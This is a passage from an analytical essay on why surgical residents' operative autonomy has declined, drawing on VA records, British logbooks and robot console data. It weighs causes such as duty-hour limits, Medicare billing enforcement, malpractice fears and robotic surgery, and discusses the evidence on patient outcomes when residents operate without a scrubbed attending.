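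The VA's evidence is stronger here, because residents fill in their own logs and have reasons to log some roles and not others. Over the same decades, first-assistant cases fell from 21.8% of logged experience to 2.5%. Assisting itself surely didn't fall nearly that much, so many residents probably stopped recording it. They do have a reason to log teaching-assistant cases, because they now need 25 of them. At Mount Carmel Health, the three chief residents who graduated in 2023 averaged 26, according to its *Operative Experience* page. That was just over the requirement, although their total of 1,254 major operations was far above the required 850. A senior resident can also teach a junior while a scrubbed attending directs them both. The rise in teaching is welcome, but it doesn't offset the fall in resident autonomy at the VA.

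Urology case logs also suggest that autonomy declined, though more weakly than the VA records do. In *Trends in Urology Resident Surgical Autonomy*, Lynch, Samuel and colleagues (2025) gave 364 chief residents at 11 institutions an autonomy score based on whether they had logged each case as assistant, surgeon or teaching surgeon. The average score fell by only 0.007 a year from 2010 to 2021, and scores varied much more between institutions than within them. But the score would miss the main change in VA urology, because a resident can log the same role whether or not the attending scrubs.

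### British trainees

British logbooks record where the trainer was during the operation. Trainees enter one code if the trainer scrubbed and another if the trainer did not scrub but stayed in the theatre or came in regularly. They enter "performed" if they did the whole operation with the trainer out of the theatre.

*Changing Autonomy in Operative Experience Through UK General Surgery Training* (Elsey, Griffiths and colleagues, 2018) used these codes to study 311 general surgery trainees who had completed specialty training by 2016. The average trainee logged 2,060 operations during specialty training, assisting in 493, operating with the trainer scrubbed in 602, and operating with the trainer unscrubbed but at hand in 198. In the other 768, the trainee operated, or taught someone more junior, without the trainer there.

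How quickly trainees gained independence depended on the operation:

| Operation | Unsupervised, first year of specialty training | Unsupervised, final year |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix removal | 78.0% | 91.2% |
| Gallbladder removal | 11.9% | 47.2% |
| Emergency opening of the abdomen | 17.7% | 40.6% |
| Removal of part of the colon | 5.6% | 17.4% |

Excluding cases in which they assisted, these trainees operated without a scrubbed trainer about 62% of the time, compared with 15% in the VA records that Kashner and colleagues studied. Seniority explains part of the gap, since the British trainees had at least four years of postgraduate experience before the study began, while the VA figure includes interns. The VA figure also covers every surgical specialty. But it is hard to attribute a fourfold difference to these factors alone, and British hospitals evidently allow trainees much more independence.

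Trainees enter these codes themselves, though supervisors review the logbooks and overstating one's role counts as dishonesty. Elsey and colleagues point out that a code may show only who was available. The trainer has to scrub if nobody else can assist, as in a small VA hospital. Their study also follows one cohort through training, so it can't show whether British trainees have less autonomy than their predecessors.

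The best British evidence for a trend over calendar years comes from hip replacements. *The risk of revision surgery after trainee-led primary total hip replacement* (Howgate, Garfjeld Roberts et al., 2024) covers 9,999 of them at one university hospital. Trainees had no consultant as first assistant in 62.4% of the operations they led in 2005–2010, but in only 40.8% in 2015–2020. From 2015 to 2020, 2.7% of these unsupervised replacements needed another operation within a year, compared with 1.0% of those led by consultants, although the rates were similar over the full 15 years.

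The fall looks smaller when measured against all the hospital's hip replacements. Trainees led 38.6% of them in the first period and 47.6% in the last. The share that trainees led unsupervised rose from 24.1% to 27.9% and then fell to 19.4%. So the main change was that trainees led many more operations with a consultant assisting, which may have added to their experience even as it reduced their independence.

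"Unsupervised" is also imprecise here, since a consultant who stood in the theatre without assisting would not count as supervising. The hospital was unusual too, so a fall there doesn't show that there was a fall across Britain. Most of its hip trainees had already finished specialty training and were doing a fellowship, and trainees led 44.7% of its hip replacements, compared with 9.6% nationally.

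Neurosurgery in England showed no steady trend between 2019 and 2023. *A quantitative approach to understanding the effect of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Thompson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examined about 145,000 logged cases from those years. Trainees recorded 26% of cases as "performed" in 2019, 22% in 2020 and 2021, and 25% in 2023. The pandemic seems to have slightly lowered independence among English neurosurgical trainees while raising it at the VA. However, the English data cover only five years, two of them badly disrupted, which is too short a period to compare with the fifteen years of VA data.

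### What the resident does while the attending is there

None of these records can show which parts of an operation a resident did beside a scrubbed attending, but surgical robots can supply some of that detail. A surgeon using the da Vinci robot steers instruments inside the patient from a console, and the robot logs every movement. If the attending and the resident each have a console, the log shows who was moving the instruments at any moment.

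Guo and colleagues used these logs to study 59 operations that removed a lobe or segment of a lung at an American university hospital in 2022 and 2023. They calculated the trainee's share of the distance that the robot's arms travelled and of the time that the instruments were in use. Senior trainees, in their sixth or seventh year after medical school, accounted for 15% of the distance and 23% of the time. Junior residents, in their first three years, accounted for about 0% and 2%. In the 42 operations with a senior trainee, the trainee did more than half of the operation in only two cases when measured by distance and six when measured by time.

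Even these percentages may overstate the trainees' share of the work. Experienced surgeons work faster and waste less movement, so a trainee who did half the work would probably account for more than half of the distance and time. The log also cannot show who made the decisions.

Other features of the study make autonomy look rarer than it usually is. Four of the eight senior trainees were emergency-surgery fellows on a temporary rotation, so attendings probably trusted them less with lung operations. The study also excluded wedge resections, which are simpler and more accessible to trainees. It can't show a decline, because it covers only three attendings at one hospital and has no earlier data. But it does show how little operating a trainee may do in a case that both surgeons attend from start to finish. It also avoids a growing problem with the VA's code, which is that a surgeon at a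 robotic console doesn't need to be scrubbed.

In the logs, senior trainees did 42% of the cutting of the ligament below the lung, measured by time, but only 14% of the work of freeing the pulmonary artery, where a slip can cause severe bleeding. Freeing the artery was also the only step at which seventh-year trainees did significantly more than sixth-years, 17% of the time against 3%. Attendings were handing over the most dangerous step gradually, but they still did about five sixths of it when the trainee was in the seventh year.

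## Why autonomy fell: rules, liability, money and attendings' choices

Surgeons usually blame the decline in autonomy on shorter working hours, Medicare's payment rules, malpractice suits, pressure to operate quickly and new technology. Most of these changes are easy to document, but it is much harder to show that they reduced residents' autonomy, because several came at about the same time and the best records of autonomy begin only in 2004.

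### The death of Libby Zion

Libby Zion, an 18-year-old student, died in a New York hospital in March 1984, hours after arriving with a flu-like illness and strange jerking movements. Two residents, one of them in the first year of training, consulted her family's doctor and gave her pethidine, an opioid that can react fatally with the antidepressant she was taking. The first-year resident, who was covering about 40 patients, dealt with Zion's growing agitation by phone while the other slept in a nearby building. Her temperature reached 42°C by morning, and her heart stopped.

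Zion's father blamed overworked residents and poor staffing, and the case drew national attention. New York's health commissioner set up a committee under Bertrand Bell, a doctor known for criticising how little supervision trainees received. The Bell Commission recommended that attendings be present at all times, and that residents work no more than 80 hours a week and 24 hours at a stretch. New York adopted these recommendations in 1989, 14 years before the first national limit.

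The recommendation about attendings affects autonomy more directly than the limit on hours, because a resident has less reason to decide anything alone at night if an attending is in the hospital. Zion's case explains why regulators wanted more supervision. But she was not a surgical patient, and the residents' mistakes were in prescribing and monitoring, so her case isn't evidence of how much residents were operating alone in the 1980s or how quickly that changed.

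The pressure grew in 2000, when the Institute of Medicine estimated that preventable errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 American hospital patients a year. According to the American College of Surgeons, later researchers thought the estimate was too high, but it led hospitals to pay more attention to errors. The College also thinks many rules from this period assume that residents with more freedom make more mistakes, though that doesn't show whether the rules reduced their freedom.

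### Shorter hours and the number of operations

The national limits of 2003 capped shifts as well as the working week. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency on patients and physicians* (Daitch, Poran and Leibovici, 2025) describes a limit of 24 hours, with up to six more for certain duties. In 2011 the ACGME cut the maximum shift for first-year residents to 16 hours. It later dropped that rule, after evidence that shorter shifts broke up teams and led to more handovers. Europe has enforced a stricter weekly limit of 48 hours for doctors since 2009.

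Surgeons who blame limits on work hours for the decline in autonomy usually argue that residents who spend less time in the hospital do fewer operations, improve more slowly and so earn less trust. The easiest part of this argument to check is the number of operations residents do, and two systematic reviews found no clear fall in it.

In a 2023 review by Ashraf and colleagues, as summarised by Lazar and colleagues, 11 studies found that the limits had a neutral or positive effect on the number of operations, and seven found a negative effect. A tally like this gives a single-hospital study the same weight as a national one and doesn't show how large the effects were.

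Daitch and colleagues combined six studies of general surgery residents. On average, the number of operations fell by 0.65 standard deviations after shifts became shorter, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a rise of 0.04 to a fall of 1.34. This result is too uncertain to establish a fall, but it doesn't show that the number held steady either, since a fall of 0.65 standard deviations would be substantial. Results also varied widely among the six studies. In other surgical specialties, ten studies found a decrease, eight no significant change and three an increase.

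The national logbooks are better evidence than either review because they cover every general surgery program in the country. Drake and colleagues found that residents logged almost the same average number of cases before and after the 80-hour limit, so shorter hours probably did not cut the total by much.

The total number of operations residents perform could stay the same while they lost autonomy in other ways. Daitch and colleagues cite an earlier review by Awan and colleagues, which found that junior residents lost operating experience and that clinical responsibilities moved to senior residents. A resident who starts operating a year later may still reach the same total by graduation, but attendings will have had a year less to learn what that resident can do.

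Familiarity between attendings and residents seems to affect autonomy. Senders, Brady and colleagues surveyed 60 attendings and 38 residents for *Factors Influencing the Entrustment of Resident Operative Autonomy*, all in one program that included a university, a county and a VA hospital. On average, both groups agreed that residents get more autonomy the longer they spend on an attending's service. Attendings averaged 5.90 and residents 6.16 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Shift limits could plausibly reduce autonomy by splitting up residents' time with each attending.

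Yet the same people did not think the limits had done so. Attendings rated that statement 3.33 and residents 3.47, both on the side of disagreement. Their opinion is some evidence, but the residents had never worked without the limits, and 62% of the attendings had trained in 2000 or later.

Paperwork takes up part of the hours that remain. Lazar and colleagues cite a study in which residents spent about 30% of an 80-hour week, or 24 hours, on documentation and electronic records. They suggest that, as a result, junior residents miss straightforward operations or join them only alongside a more senior resident.

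The timing also suggests that the hours limit wasn't the main cause. Residents who started under it in 2003 finished in 2008, so most of its effect should have appeared by then. But residents at the VA performed far fewer operations without a scrubbed attending in 2014–2019 than in 2004–2008. The later 16-hour shift limit applied only to interns, who operate little.

### What Medicare pays for

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, pays teaching hospitals for part of the time attendings spend teaching and pays attendings a fee for each patient they treat. If an attending charged that fee for an operation a resident did alone, Medicare might pay twice for the same work. GAO's *Medicare* (1998), a report by Congress's audit office, describes this as a long-standing concern behind Medicare's scrutiny of attendings' bills. The payment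 rule therefore has a different origin from the supervision rules that followed Zion's death.

Under the rule, published in the eCFR (the government's online collection of federal regulations), attendings can charge for an operation involving a resident only if they are present "during all critical portions of the procedure" and immediately available for the rest. They do not have to be there while the resident opens and closes the incision. For procedures done through an endoscope, such as an examination of the bowel, the attending must be present for the entire viewing.

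*Teaching Physician Services* (2011), instructions from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, lets an attending charge for two overlapping operations only if present for the critical portions of both, so those portions can't coincide. Once involved in the second operation, the attending must arrange for another qualified surgeon to help the resident in the first if necessary. An attending with three operations going at once cannot charge the surgeon's fee for any of them. These rules make it expensive for one attending to leave several residents operating at the same time.

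Accounts of the rule differ on whether the attending must scrub. The American College of Surgeons wrote that Medicare has required attendings to be "present and scrubbed" for critical portions since 2002. Neither the regulation nor the 2011 instructions mentions scrubbing. Palmetto GBA's *Teaching Physicians*, guidance from a company that processes Medicare claims, defines "physically present" as being in the same room as the patient. The regulation dates from 1995 and the government did not amend it until 2018, but Medicare revised its instructions to claims processors in November 2002. The College may have had that revision in mind.

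Medicare's rule discourages attendings from being absent but does not require them to scrub, which limits how much of the decline it can explain. When a resident removes a gallbladder, the attending must be in the room, at least during the dissection around the bile duct, but can watch unscrubbed while the resident performs the whole operation. The VA would count that operation as resident-primary. Individual hospitals may have stricter policies, and a cautious attending may scrub to leave no doubt about compliance.

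The main change in the 1990s was that the government enforced the requirement more strictly. According to GAO, guidance from 1969 had already required attendings to be present at major operations. But in a 1994 internal memo, the Medicare agency conceded that the instructions were ambiguous and "have not been vigorously enforced". The agency issued its clearer regulation in December 1995, the same month the University of Pennsylvania agreed to pay about $30 million over disputed bills, without admitting wrongdoing.

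By April 1998, four universities had settled for a total of $67.6 million, and the government had begun or planned audits at 37 more institutions. Hospitals had good reason to settle because, under the False Claims Act, they could owe three times the damages plus $5,000 to $10,000 for every false claim. Even a hospital with nearly perfect bills could lose money on an audit. Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center's audit found $778 in errors and, by the hospital's estimate, cost $1.7 million.

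After this, hospitals had a strong incentive to get attendings into the operating room and to document their presence. But the audits covered inpatient care in general, including ward visits and inflated charges, so the settlements don't show how often surgeons had been absent from operations. GAO had found in 1986 that 49% of the claims it reviewed lacked adequate evidence of the attending's presence, but some of those attendings may have been there without recording it.

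Enforcement probably stopped residents from performing some operations with the attending away. But it does not explain well the later decline in autonomy at the VA, because Medicare generally does not pay for care in VA hospitals. Many VA attendings also work at university hospitals and may have brought their habits with them. But the audits were in the 1990s, and those habits would have had to keep spreading for another 15 years or more.

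### Pressure to operate quickly

A 1989 law created the fee schedule that Medicare uses to pay doctors. The schedule values each service in relative value units, which many hospitals also use to measure their surgeons' productivity. A surgeon who takes longer over an operation earns no more for it. If an attending does four one-hour operations in a day, and each takes 15 minutes longer when the resident leads, the attending loses an hour, which is enough time for a fifth operation.

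The American College of Surgeons argues that this makes attendings less willing to let residents operate. When Senders and colleagues surveyed both groups, residents agreed more strongly than attendings that their institution's focus on efficiency prevented autonomy (an average of 5.50, against a close-to-neutral 4.27). Residents also thought that a shortage of operating-room time reduced their autonomy (5.09), whereas attendings tended to disagree (3.71).

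An attending who is running late may also take over a difficult step for a few minutes, which changes neither the VA code nor the resident's logbook entry. Pressure for speed could therefore have reduced autonomy more than the records show, but the direct evidence for this is mostly residents' opinion.

### Who is sued

If a resident makes a mistake, the patient can sue the resident, the attending and the hospital. Zion's father sued the doctors and the hospital. In 1995 a jury ordered the two residents and the family's doctor to pay a total of $375,000. The jury found that the hospital was negligent in leaving the first-year resident in charge of 40 patients, but that this had not directly caused Zion's death.

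An attending who lets a resident operate therefore takes on a legal risk for someone else's work. The College illustrates this with *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), a weak example because no resident was involved. A patient injured in brain surgery sued because the surgeon had not fully disclosed his inexperience, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin sided with the patient. If anything, the case gives surgeons a reason to tell patients who will be operating.

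Surgeons may fear lawsuits more than is justified by how often residents cause them. The College describes a study by Rogers and colleagues (2006) of 444 closed malpractice claims, which are claims that insurers had finished handling. More than one clinician played a significant part in 62% of the cases, and 82% of the errors involved how the hospital's systems worked. In 58% of the cases that involved a lack of skill or knowledge, the problem was an attending who had too little experience of the operation. Regenbogen and colleagues (2007) extended this work and concluded that stricter supervision of trainees would probably address only a minority of technical errors.

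These studies are good evidence that residents' freedom is not the main source of surgical lawsuits, but much weaker evidence about what supervision prevents. Attendings were probably already watching most of the trainees in these hospitals, and a mistake that an attending stopped in time never became a claim. Insurers' files also don't record how many operations residents and attendings performed without being sued, so they can't show whose operations were riskier.

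In the survey by Senders and colleagues, residents tended to agree that malpractice concerns prevent autonomy (4.89), while attendings tended to disagree (3.35). Fewer than 10% of respondents named malpractice among the three most significant barriers. Attendings may not like to admit that they are protecting themselves, but they may also be thinking of particular patients, since 53% said they had seen a complication result directly from a resident's participation.

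A better test would compare how residents' autonomy changed in states that capped malpractice damages and in states that did not. The VA offers a rough substitute, because a patient harmed there usually has to sue the federal government rather than the surgeon. If fear of being sued were the main cause, autonomy should have fallen less at the VA than it did.

### What patients accept

More patients support training surgeons than would let a resident operate on them. The American College of Surgeons' *Perceptions of resident operative autonomy* reviews several surveys. In a survey of 200 patients by Cowles and colleagues, 91% thought that training future surgeons was important, but only 68% would agree to a resident performing part of their operation. In another, 46% would let a senior resident be the primary surgeon for weight-loss surgery, but 14% would if the attending did not scrub in.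 In a third, the share who would consent fell from 94% to 18.2% as the resident's role grew.

Patients' answers about resident participation depend on how they are asked. More than 90% of cataract patients accepted a resident's participation after a discussion specifically about it. Many patients don't know that interns and residents already have a medical degree, so they may sound more worried in a survey that mentions "residents" without explanation than they would when talking to a surgeon in person.

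Patients' reluctance could have caused the decline only if patients had become more reluctant or surgeons had begun asking them more often. Surgeons plausibly do ask more often, because expectations about disclosure have risen, but surveys taken at a single time can't measure either change. Fewer than 10% of the attendings and residents in Senders and colleagues' survey considered patients' expectations a major barrier.

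### Keyhole surgery and robots

In open surgery, the attending needs a second pair of hands in the wound, so the resident takes part in almost every step, and the attending can hand over a little more each time. In keyhole surgery, both watch a screen while one of them controls the main instruments. With a robot, the attending can do nearly everything alone from the console.

Matthew Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2019) gives the best account of what this does to training. Beane spent two years observing open and robotic surgery at five sites, then interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 leading teaching hospitals. Residents learned open surgery in the traditional way, by taking on more of each operation. In robotic surgery, most had too small a role to learn this way, and only a minority became competent.

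Those who did succeed broke the usual rules of training. They specialised in robotics early and so got less broad experience. They rehearsed on simulators and watched recordings, although their teachers valued practice on real patients. They also found chances to operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision, sometimes less than hospital policy called for. So most residents lost autonomy with robotic surgery, while a few got a great deal of it in settings where nobody had planned for it.

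Beane's work has an advantage over most evidence on the causes of the decline, because it compares two ways of operating during the same years and under the same rules on hours and payment. It also agrees with the robot logs Guo and colleagues analysed, which show that even senior trainees did little of the operating. But Beane set out to study how residents learn, and fieldwork at a few hospitals can't show how much of the national decline robots caused.

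Robotic and keyhole surgery can't have caused most of the fall in autonomy at the VA. Leg amputations were among the operations that residents most often did without a scrubbed attending, and surgeons don't use robots for those. Keyhole gallbladder removal was already standard before the VA series began. The resident-primary share also fell almost as steeply in emergency surgery, where robots were uncommon, as in planned surgery. Robots may have mattered more in chest surgery, where the fall was steepest.

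New techniques can also make operations harder to hand over. In Senders and colleagues' survey, difficulty was the most commonly named barrier, chosen by 77% of attendings and 55% of residents. It probably explains why residents get little autonomy in complex operations, but it is a less convincing explanation for hernia repairs and amputations.

### Whom attendings trust

All these pressures affect autonomy through the attending, who decides during each operation how much to let the resident do. In *What factors influence attending surgeon decisions about resident autonomy in the operating room?*, Williams, George and colleagues (2017) examined 7,297 operations performed by 487 residents and rated by 424 attendings in 14 programs. The resident's performance was the best predictor of autonomy, followed by how much autonomy the attending usually gave, the resident's level of training and the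 difficulty of the case. Together, the four factors accounted for 54% of the variation in autonomy.

Williams and colleagues compared residents' performance and autonomy in the same operation, and the same attending judged both. An attending who lets a resident do more may also see more to praise, so the study probably overstates how closely autonomy follows skill. The American College of Surgeons incorrectly described the study as showing that performance in one case predicts autonomy in the next, which would suggest that attendings respond to skill they have already seen.

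A later analysis of 8,798 ratings, *Is the operative autonomy granted to a resident consistent with operative performance quality* (2018), compared the two judgments directly:

| Attending's rating of performance | Meaningful autonomy | Less autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Practice-ready or better | 38% | About 6% |
| Not practice-ready | 13.8% | 42% |

Residents had meaningful autonomy in about 86% of the operations they performed well enough to do independently, and in about 25% of the others. The published summary describes good performances as 20 times more likely to come with autonomy. That seems to be an odds ratio, since 86% is about three and a half times 25%.

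Overall, attendings gave autonomy to residents who were not ready more often than they withheld it from residents who were. The pattern was reversed for fifth-year residents, who were practice-ready without meaningful autonomy in 9.7% of their operations and had autonomy without being practice-ready in 7.5%. These residents are about to work unsupervised, so they have the least time left to make up for lost practice.

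Ten of the 429 attendings, or 2.3%, never gave a resident meaningful autonomy. Some may have had few ratings or done unusually hard operations. Even if all ten were unwilling, they are too few to matter much nationally, though a resident who spends months with one of them could lose a good deal of autonomy. Williams and colleagues recommend that residents perform each procedure with many different attendings, because an attending's usual habit doesn't depend on the resident's ability. That advice conflicts with the finding that residents earn more autonomy by spending longer with the same attending. A program could do both by giving residents several long rotations instead of many short ones.

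Attendings and residents also disagree about what holds residents back. In Senders and colleagues' survey, 72% of attendings named residents' skill as a major barrier, compared with 32% of residents. Attendings' lack of confidence was named by 58% of residents and 17% of attendings.

Senior residents often get less autonomy than both they and their attendings expect. The American College of Surgeons describes a study that asked 30 attendings and 33 residents how much autonomy they would expect residents to have in six common operations. Both groups expected senior residents to need no more than passive help in five of the six, but senior residents reached that level in 44% of operations.

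Some of the difference may come from who the resident is. In a study of thoracic surgery trainees that the College cites, men reported meaningful autonomy in almost twice as many cases as women did, and the attendings' perceptions were significantly different. Attendings may have treated women worse without noticing, or men and women may have judged similar help differently. In a study of 63 operations, attendings showed more trust in residents who shared their attitude to risk.

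Unequal treatment of women is a serious problem, but it can't explain much of the decline. Women now make up almost 40% of surgical trainees. Even if they got half as much autonomy as men in every specialty, and their share of trainees had risen from zero to 40%, average autonomy would have fallen by only 20%. In routine surgery at the VA, it fell by two thirds. The real effect would be smaller than 20%, since women were already training as surgeons in 2004.

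Residents' performance may likewise explain why one resident gets more autonomy than another today, but it would explain the decline only if residents had become less skilled. That may be true, in which case weaker skills led to the loss of autonomy, the reverse of the usual argument. The effect could also run both ways, with less practice leading to less skill and then to less trust. Senders and colleagues found that the autonomy attendings reported giving did not differ by the decade in which they trained, even though older attendings had trained with more freedom.

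### How the explanations compare

Robotic surgery is the cause with the strongest direct evidence, because Beane could compare it with open surgery in the same period, but it affects only some operations. Medicare's enforcement ranks second because the penalties were large and attendings could avoid them by being in the room, although nobody measured how it changed residents' autonomy. The limits on hours rank lower, since the number of operations barely changed and their effect on trust between residents and attendings is mostly conjecture. Pressure for speed is plausible, but the evidence for it is mainly residents' opinions. The evidence is weakest for fear of lawsuits and for patients' reluctance.

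This order of causes applies to American surgery as a whole, but none of them explains the VA's decline well. The VA may have tightened its own practice, since it has retired the code that let an attending be outside the operating suite. Attendings may also have to scrub in when there are too few residents to assist each other. They may have become more careful, too, because the VA records every complication within 30 days. In Senders and colleagues' survey, residents thought scrutiny of outcomes reduced their autonomy (4.67), but attendings did not (3.39).

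The causes of the fall in autonomy are hard to separate because they overlapped. New York's rules and the law behind Medicare's fee schedule both date from 1989, and the audits ran through the late 1990s. The national limit on residents' hours followed in 2003, when surgeons were beginning to use robots.

One way to isolate the effect of shorter hours is to compare New York with other states. New York had an 80-hour weekly limit from 1989, while most other states had none until 2003, and Medicare's rules were the same everywhere. If shorter hours reduce autonomy, then after 2003 it should have fallen more in other states than in New York, as measured, for example, by how often residents logged cases as teaching assistants. The comparison would probably understate the effect, because many New York hospitals ignored the limit for years.

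## How patients fare when residents operate

In most studies, patients did about as well when residents operated without a scrubbed attending as when an attending scrubbed in, which makes closer supervision harder to defend. But attendings had decided which residents could operate this way, and on which patients. The results suggest that they chose well, but are much weaker evidence of what would happen if they stepped back more often.

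### Matched operations at the VA

*Association between operative autonomy of surgical residents and patient outcomes* (Oliver, Kunac and colleagues, 2022) is the largest comparison, covering 1,319,020 VA operations from July 2004 to September 2019. Residents performed 138,750 of them without a scrubbed attending, attendings performed 308,724 alone, and residents and attendings performed the other 871,546 together.

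Oliver and colleagues compared these groups by propensity matching. They used the records to estimate how likely each patient was to have a resident operate without a scrubbed attending. They then paired each patient who had such an operation with one who was about equally likely to have one but did not, and compared the outcomes. The estimate accounted for the patient's age, sex, race, general health, independence in daily life and other illnesses, as well as the year, the exact procedure, whether it was an emergency and whether the patient stayed in hospital.

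| Resident-primary operations compared with | Attending alone | Resident with scrubbed attending |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 101,130 | 137,749 |
| Death within 30 days, odds ratio (95% interval) | 1.03 (0.95–1.12) | 1.03 (0.97–1.11) |
| Complications, odds ratio (95% interval) | 1.01 (0.97–1.05) | 0.97 (0.95–1.00) |
| Median operating time, minutes | 80 v 70 | 71 v 73 |
| Middle half of operating times, minutes | 50–123 v 41–114 | 43–113 v 45–115 |

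An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. The intervals are compatible with a difference in the odds of death of at most about 12%. In VA operations without a scrubbed attending, about 1.2% of patients die within 30 days, so a 12% increase would mean one extra death in roughly 700 operations. Complication rates could differ by at most about 0.3 percentage points. If the matching worked, the one percentage point of added risk in the earlier illustrative calculation was too high for the operations that attendings now hand over to residents.

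Residents without a scrubbed attending took ten minutes longer than attendings who operated alone, but slightly less time than residents with a scrubbed attending. So an attending could save time by taking over the operation, but probably not by scrubbing in to help. The median for resident-primary operations differs between the two columns because Oliver and colleagues could match 99% of them to joint operations but only 73% to operations by attendings alone.

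Tonelli and colleagues made the same comparison for core general surgery, using VA records from 2005 to 2021. According to the trade magazine OR Manager, they compared 11,181 operations without a scrubbed attending with 98,526 in which the attending had scrubbed. After matching, 7% of patients in each group had complications and 1% died.

Oliver and colleagues concluded that "efforts to increase autonomy are both safe and needed". Medical Xpress' *Selected procedures may be performed by surgical residents alone* (2022), a news report on the same results, more cautiously limited the finding to appropriately selected cases. Following that narrower finding would not change what attendings do, but increasing autonomy would require them to give residents operations they have so far kept for themselves.

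### More second operations

Kunac and colleagues studied only the routine general and vascular procedures that residents most often perform, and their results were less reassuring. They found no difference in deaths between resident-primary operations and those performed by attendings. But the residents' patients had higher odds of returning to the operating room (odds ratio 1.23, interval 1.15 to 1.33) and of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that lodges in the lung (1.66, interval 1.20 to 2.30).

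The extra returns to the operating room are unlikely to be due to chance, because the confidence interval is well away from 1. Chance is a more likely explanation for the difference in clots, because clots are rare and researchers who compare many complications will usually find a few differences by chance. Longer operations may also contribute to clots.

The mix of operations could account for some of the returns to the operating room. Amputations made up 17% of these resident-primary operations, and patients who lose part of a leg often need further surgery on the stump. According to Kashner and colleagues, Oliver's matched comparison, which covered every specialty, found no significant difference in reoperations. The extra returns may therefore come from differences between patients that the matching removed. Alternatively, autonomy may lead to more returns only in general and vascular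 surgery, in which case a 30-day death rate would miss that harm.

### How attendings' choices can mislead

Confounding by selection arises when people decide who gets a treatment based partly on how well each patient is likely to do. Here the treatment is resident autonomy, and an attending deciding whether to scrub in is trying to predict whether the operation will run into trouble.

The records reflect some of what attendings consider when deciding whether to let residents operate without them. In the VA operations that Kashner and colleagues studied, complexity averaged 13.6 relative value units when the attending did not scrub and 19.0 when the attending did. The operations without a scrubbed attending also had slightly healthier patients and more senior residents, with fifth-years performing 43% of them and 38% of the others. Orthopaedic attendings make similar choices. *Resident autonomy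 in orthopedic trauma* compares senior residents with fellowship-trained attendings at fixing a broken thigh bone with a metal rod. The attendings had treated the more complex fractures and the more badly injured patients.

Matching can correct for differences like these, but not for what the attending knows and nobody records. Two patients of the same age and health may both need a gallbladder removed, but one has a thin, clean gallbladder and the other has one stuck to the bowel. The attending can see this on the screen within minutes, and also knows that one resident handled last week's case well and another froze.

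A small study of bowel surgery shows how large the distortion can be. In *Does Perceived Resident Operative Autonomy Impact Patient Outcomes?* (2019), Fieber, Bailey and colleagues asked 63 residents and fellows immediately after each operation to describe their role, and linked 273 of the answers to patients' records. About 18% of patients died or had a serious complication when the trainee felt like the surgeon or teacher, compared with 24% when the trainee felt like an observer. After adjusting for differences between patients and trainees, they found that the odds were 77% lower when the trainee felt like the surgeon or teacher (odds ratio 0.23, interval 0.05 to 0.97).

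Attendings probably gave trainees the larger role in operations that were going to go well anyway. That is more plausible than a trainee's sense of being in charge preventing three quarters of deaths and serious complications. Complications may also have caused the loss of autonomy, because an attending who takes over when an operation starts to go badly would leave the trainee feeling like an observer.

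Even a perfect comparison would measure the added risk only in the operations that attendings choose to hand over. Suppose a hospital does 100 operations a month. Leaving the resident without a scrubbed attending adds no risk in 10 of them, one percentage point to the chance of a complication in another 20, and four percentage points in the remaining 70. These figures are invented, but the ordering is realistic. Attendings who judge well hand over the 10 safe operations, and a researcher who compares those with equally safe operations by scrubbed attendings correctly finds no difference.

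If the hospital then triples autonomy, it adds 20 × 0.01, or 0.2, complications a month. If it extends autonomy to every operation, it adds another 70 × 0.04, or 2.8, which brings the increase to three a month. The researcher's result was right, but it applied only to the 10 operations that attendings had already thought safe. Oliver and colleagues' study has the same limitation. Of the 871,546 operations that residents and attendings performed together, it used only the 137,749 most like those that residents performed without a scrubbed attending, and it gives no estimate for the other 84%.

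### If scrubbed attendings had stepped back

Kashner and colleagues tried to estimate how patients whose attendings scrubbed would have fared if those attendings had not. The VA has too few unscrubbed operations to match one to each scrubbed operation, so they used a regression on all 862,425 operations to estimate the effect of scrubbing itself. They adjusted for the patient's health, the complexity of the operation, the resident's year and features of the hospital.

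| Within 30 days | Attending scrubbed | Attending not scrubbed | Estimated extra cases per 1,000 scrubbed operations if the attending had not scrubbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.5% | 1.2% | 2.0 (0.04 to 4.3) |
| Complications | 9.1% | 6.4% | 6.5 (1.6 to 11.4) |
| Readmissions | 6.8% | 6.3% | 10.9 (7.0 to 15.1) |

The raw rates of death, complications and readmission were all lower without a scrubbed attending, as one would expect if attendings scrub for the harder cases. After adjustment, the odds of death would have been 14.2% higher without the scrubbed attending (interval 0.3% to 29.9%), the odds of a complication 7.9% higher and the odds of readmission 17.5% higher.

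Kashner and colleagues calculated that scrubbed attendings may have prevented 13,700 deaths at the VA over 15 years, with an interval from 270 to 28,800. They reached that total by treating the database as a one-in-eight sample and scaling up. For the operations on record, two deaths prevented per 1,000 would total about 1,500.

The interval around the estimate for deaths barely excludes zero, and the estimate depends on a model that reversed the direction of the raw difference. Kashner and colleagues checked for leftover bias and found none, but they acknowledge that such checks cannot rule it out. They also had no data on the attendings' skill.

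The results by specialty are the most useful part of the study, but their inconsistency is also the best reason to be cautious about it. When the attending did not scrub, the odds of death were 76% higher in chest surgery, 56% higher in surgery on the blood vessels of the limbs and neck, and 38% higher in orthopaedics. There was no clear difference in general surgery, and in urology the odds of death were 26% higher when the attending did scrub.

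Urologists are unlikely to be causing deaths by scrubbing in. They probably scrub in when they are worried about a patient for reasons the model didn't account for. If the same thing happens in other specialties, scrubbing in protects patients more than Kashner and colleagues estimated. Still, a hospital that wanted to give residents more autonomy would do better to start with hernia repairs and routine urology than with lung and arterial surgery, as VA attendings roughly do already.

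Kashner's results are compatible with those of the matched studies because the two sets of results concern different operations. Kashner and colleagues note that Tonelli's team also found more complications without a scrubbed attending when it used regression on all its cases instead of matching. OR Manager's summary of Tonelli's study reports no difference by either method, but one would expect the pattern Kashner describes if attendings keep the riskier operations for themselves.

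If VA attendings stopped scrubbing in for another 100 of every 1,000 resident operations, Kashner's average rates imply roughly 0.2 more deaths and 0.65 more complications. The increase should be smaller if attendings chose the safest 100. For one resident with 150 autonomous operations, the same rates imply about one extra complication, not far below the 1.5 in the illustrative calculation, and a 30% chance of an extra death.

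### Broken hips

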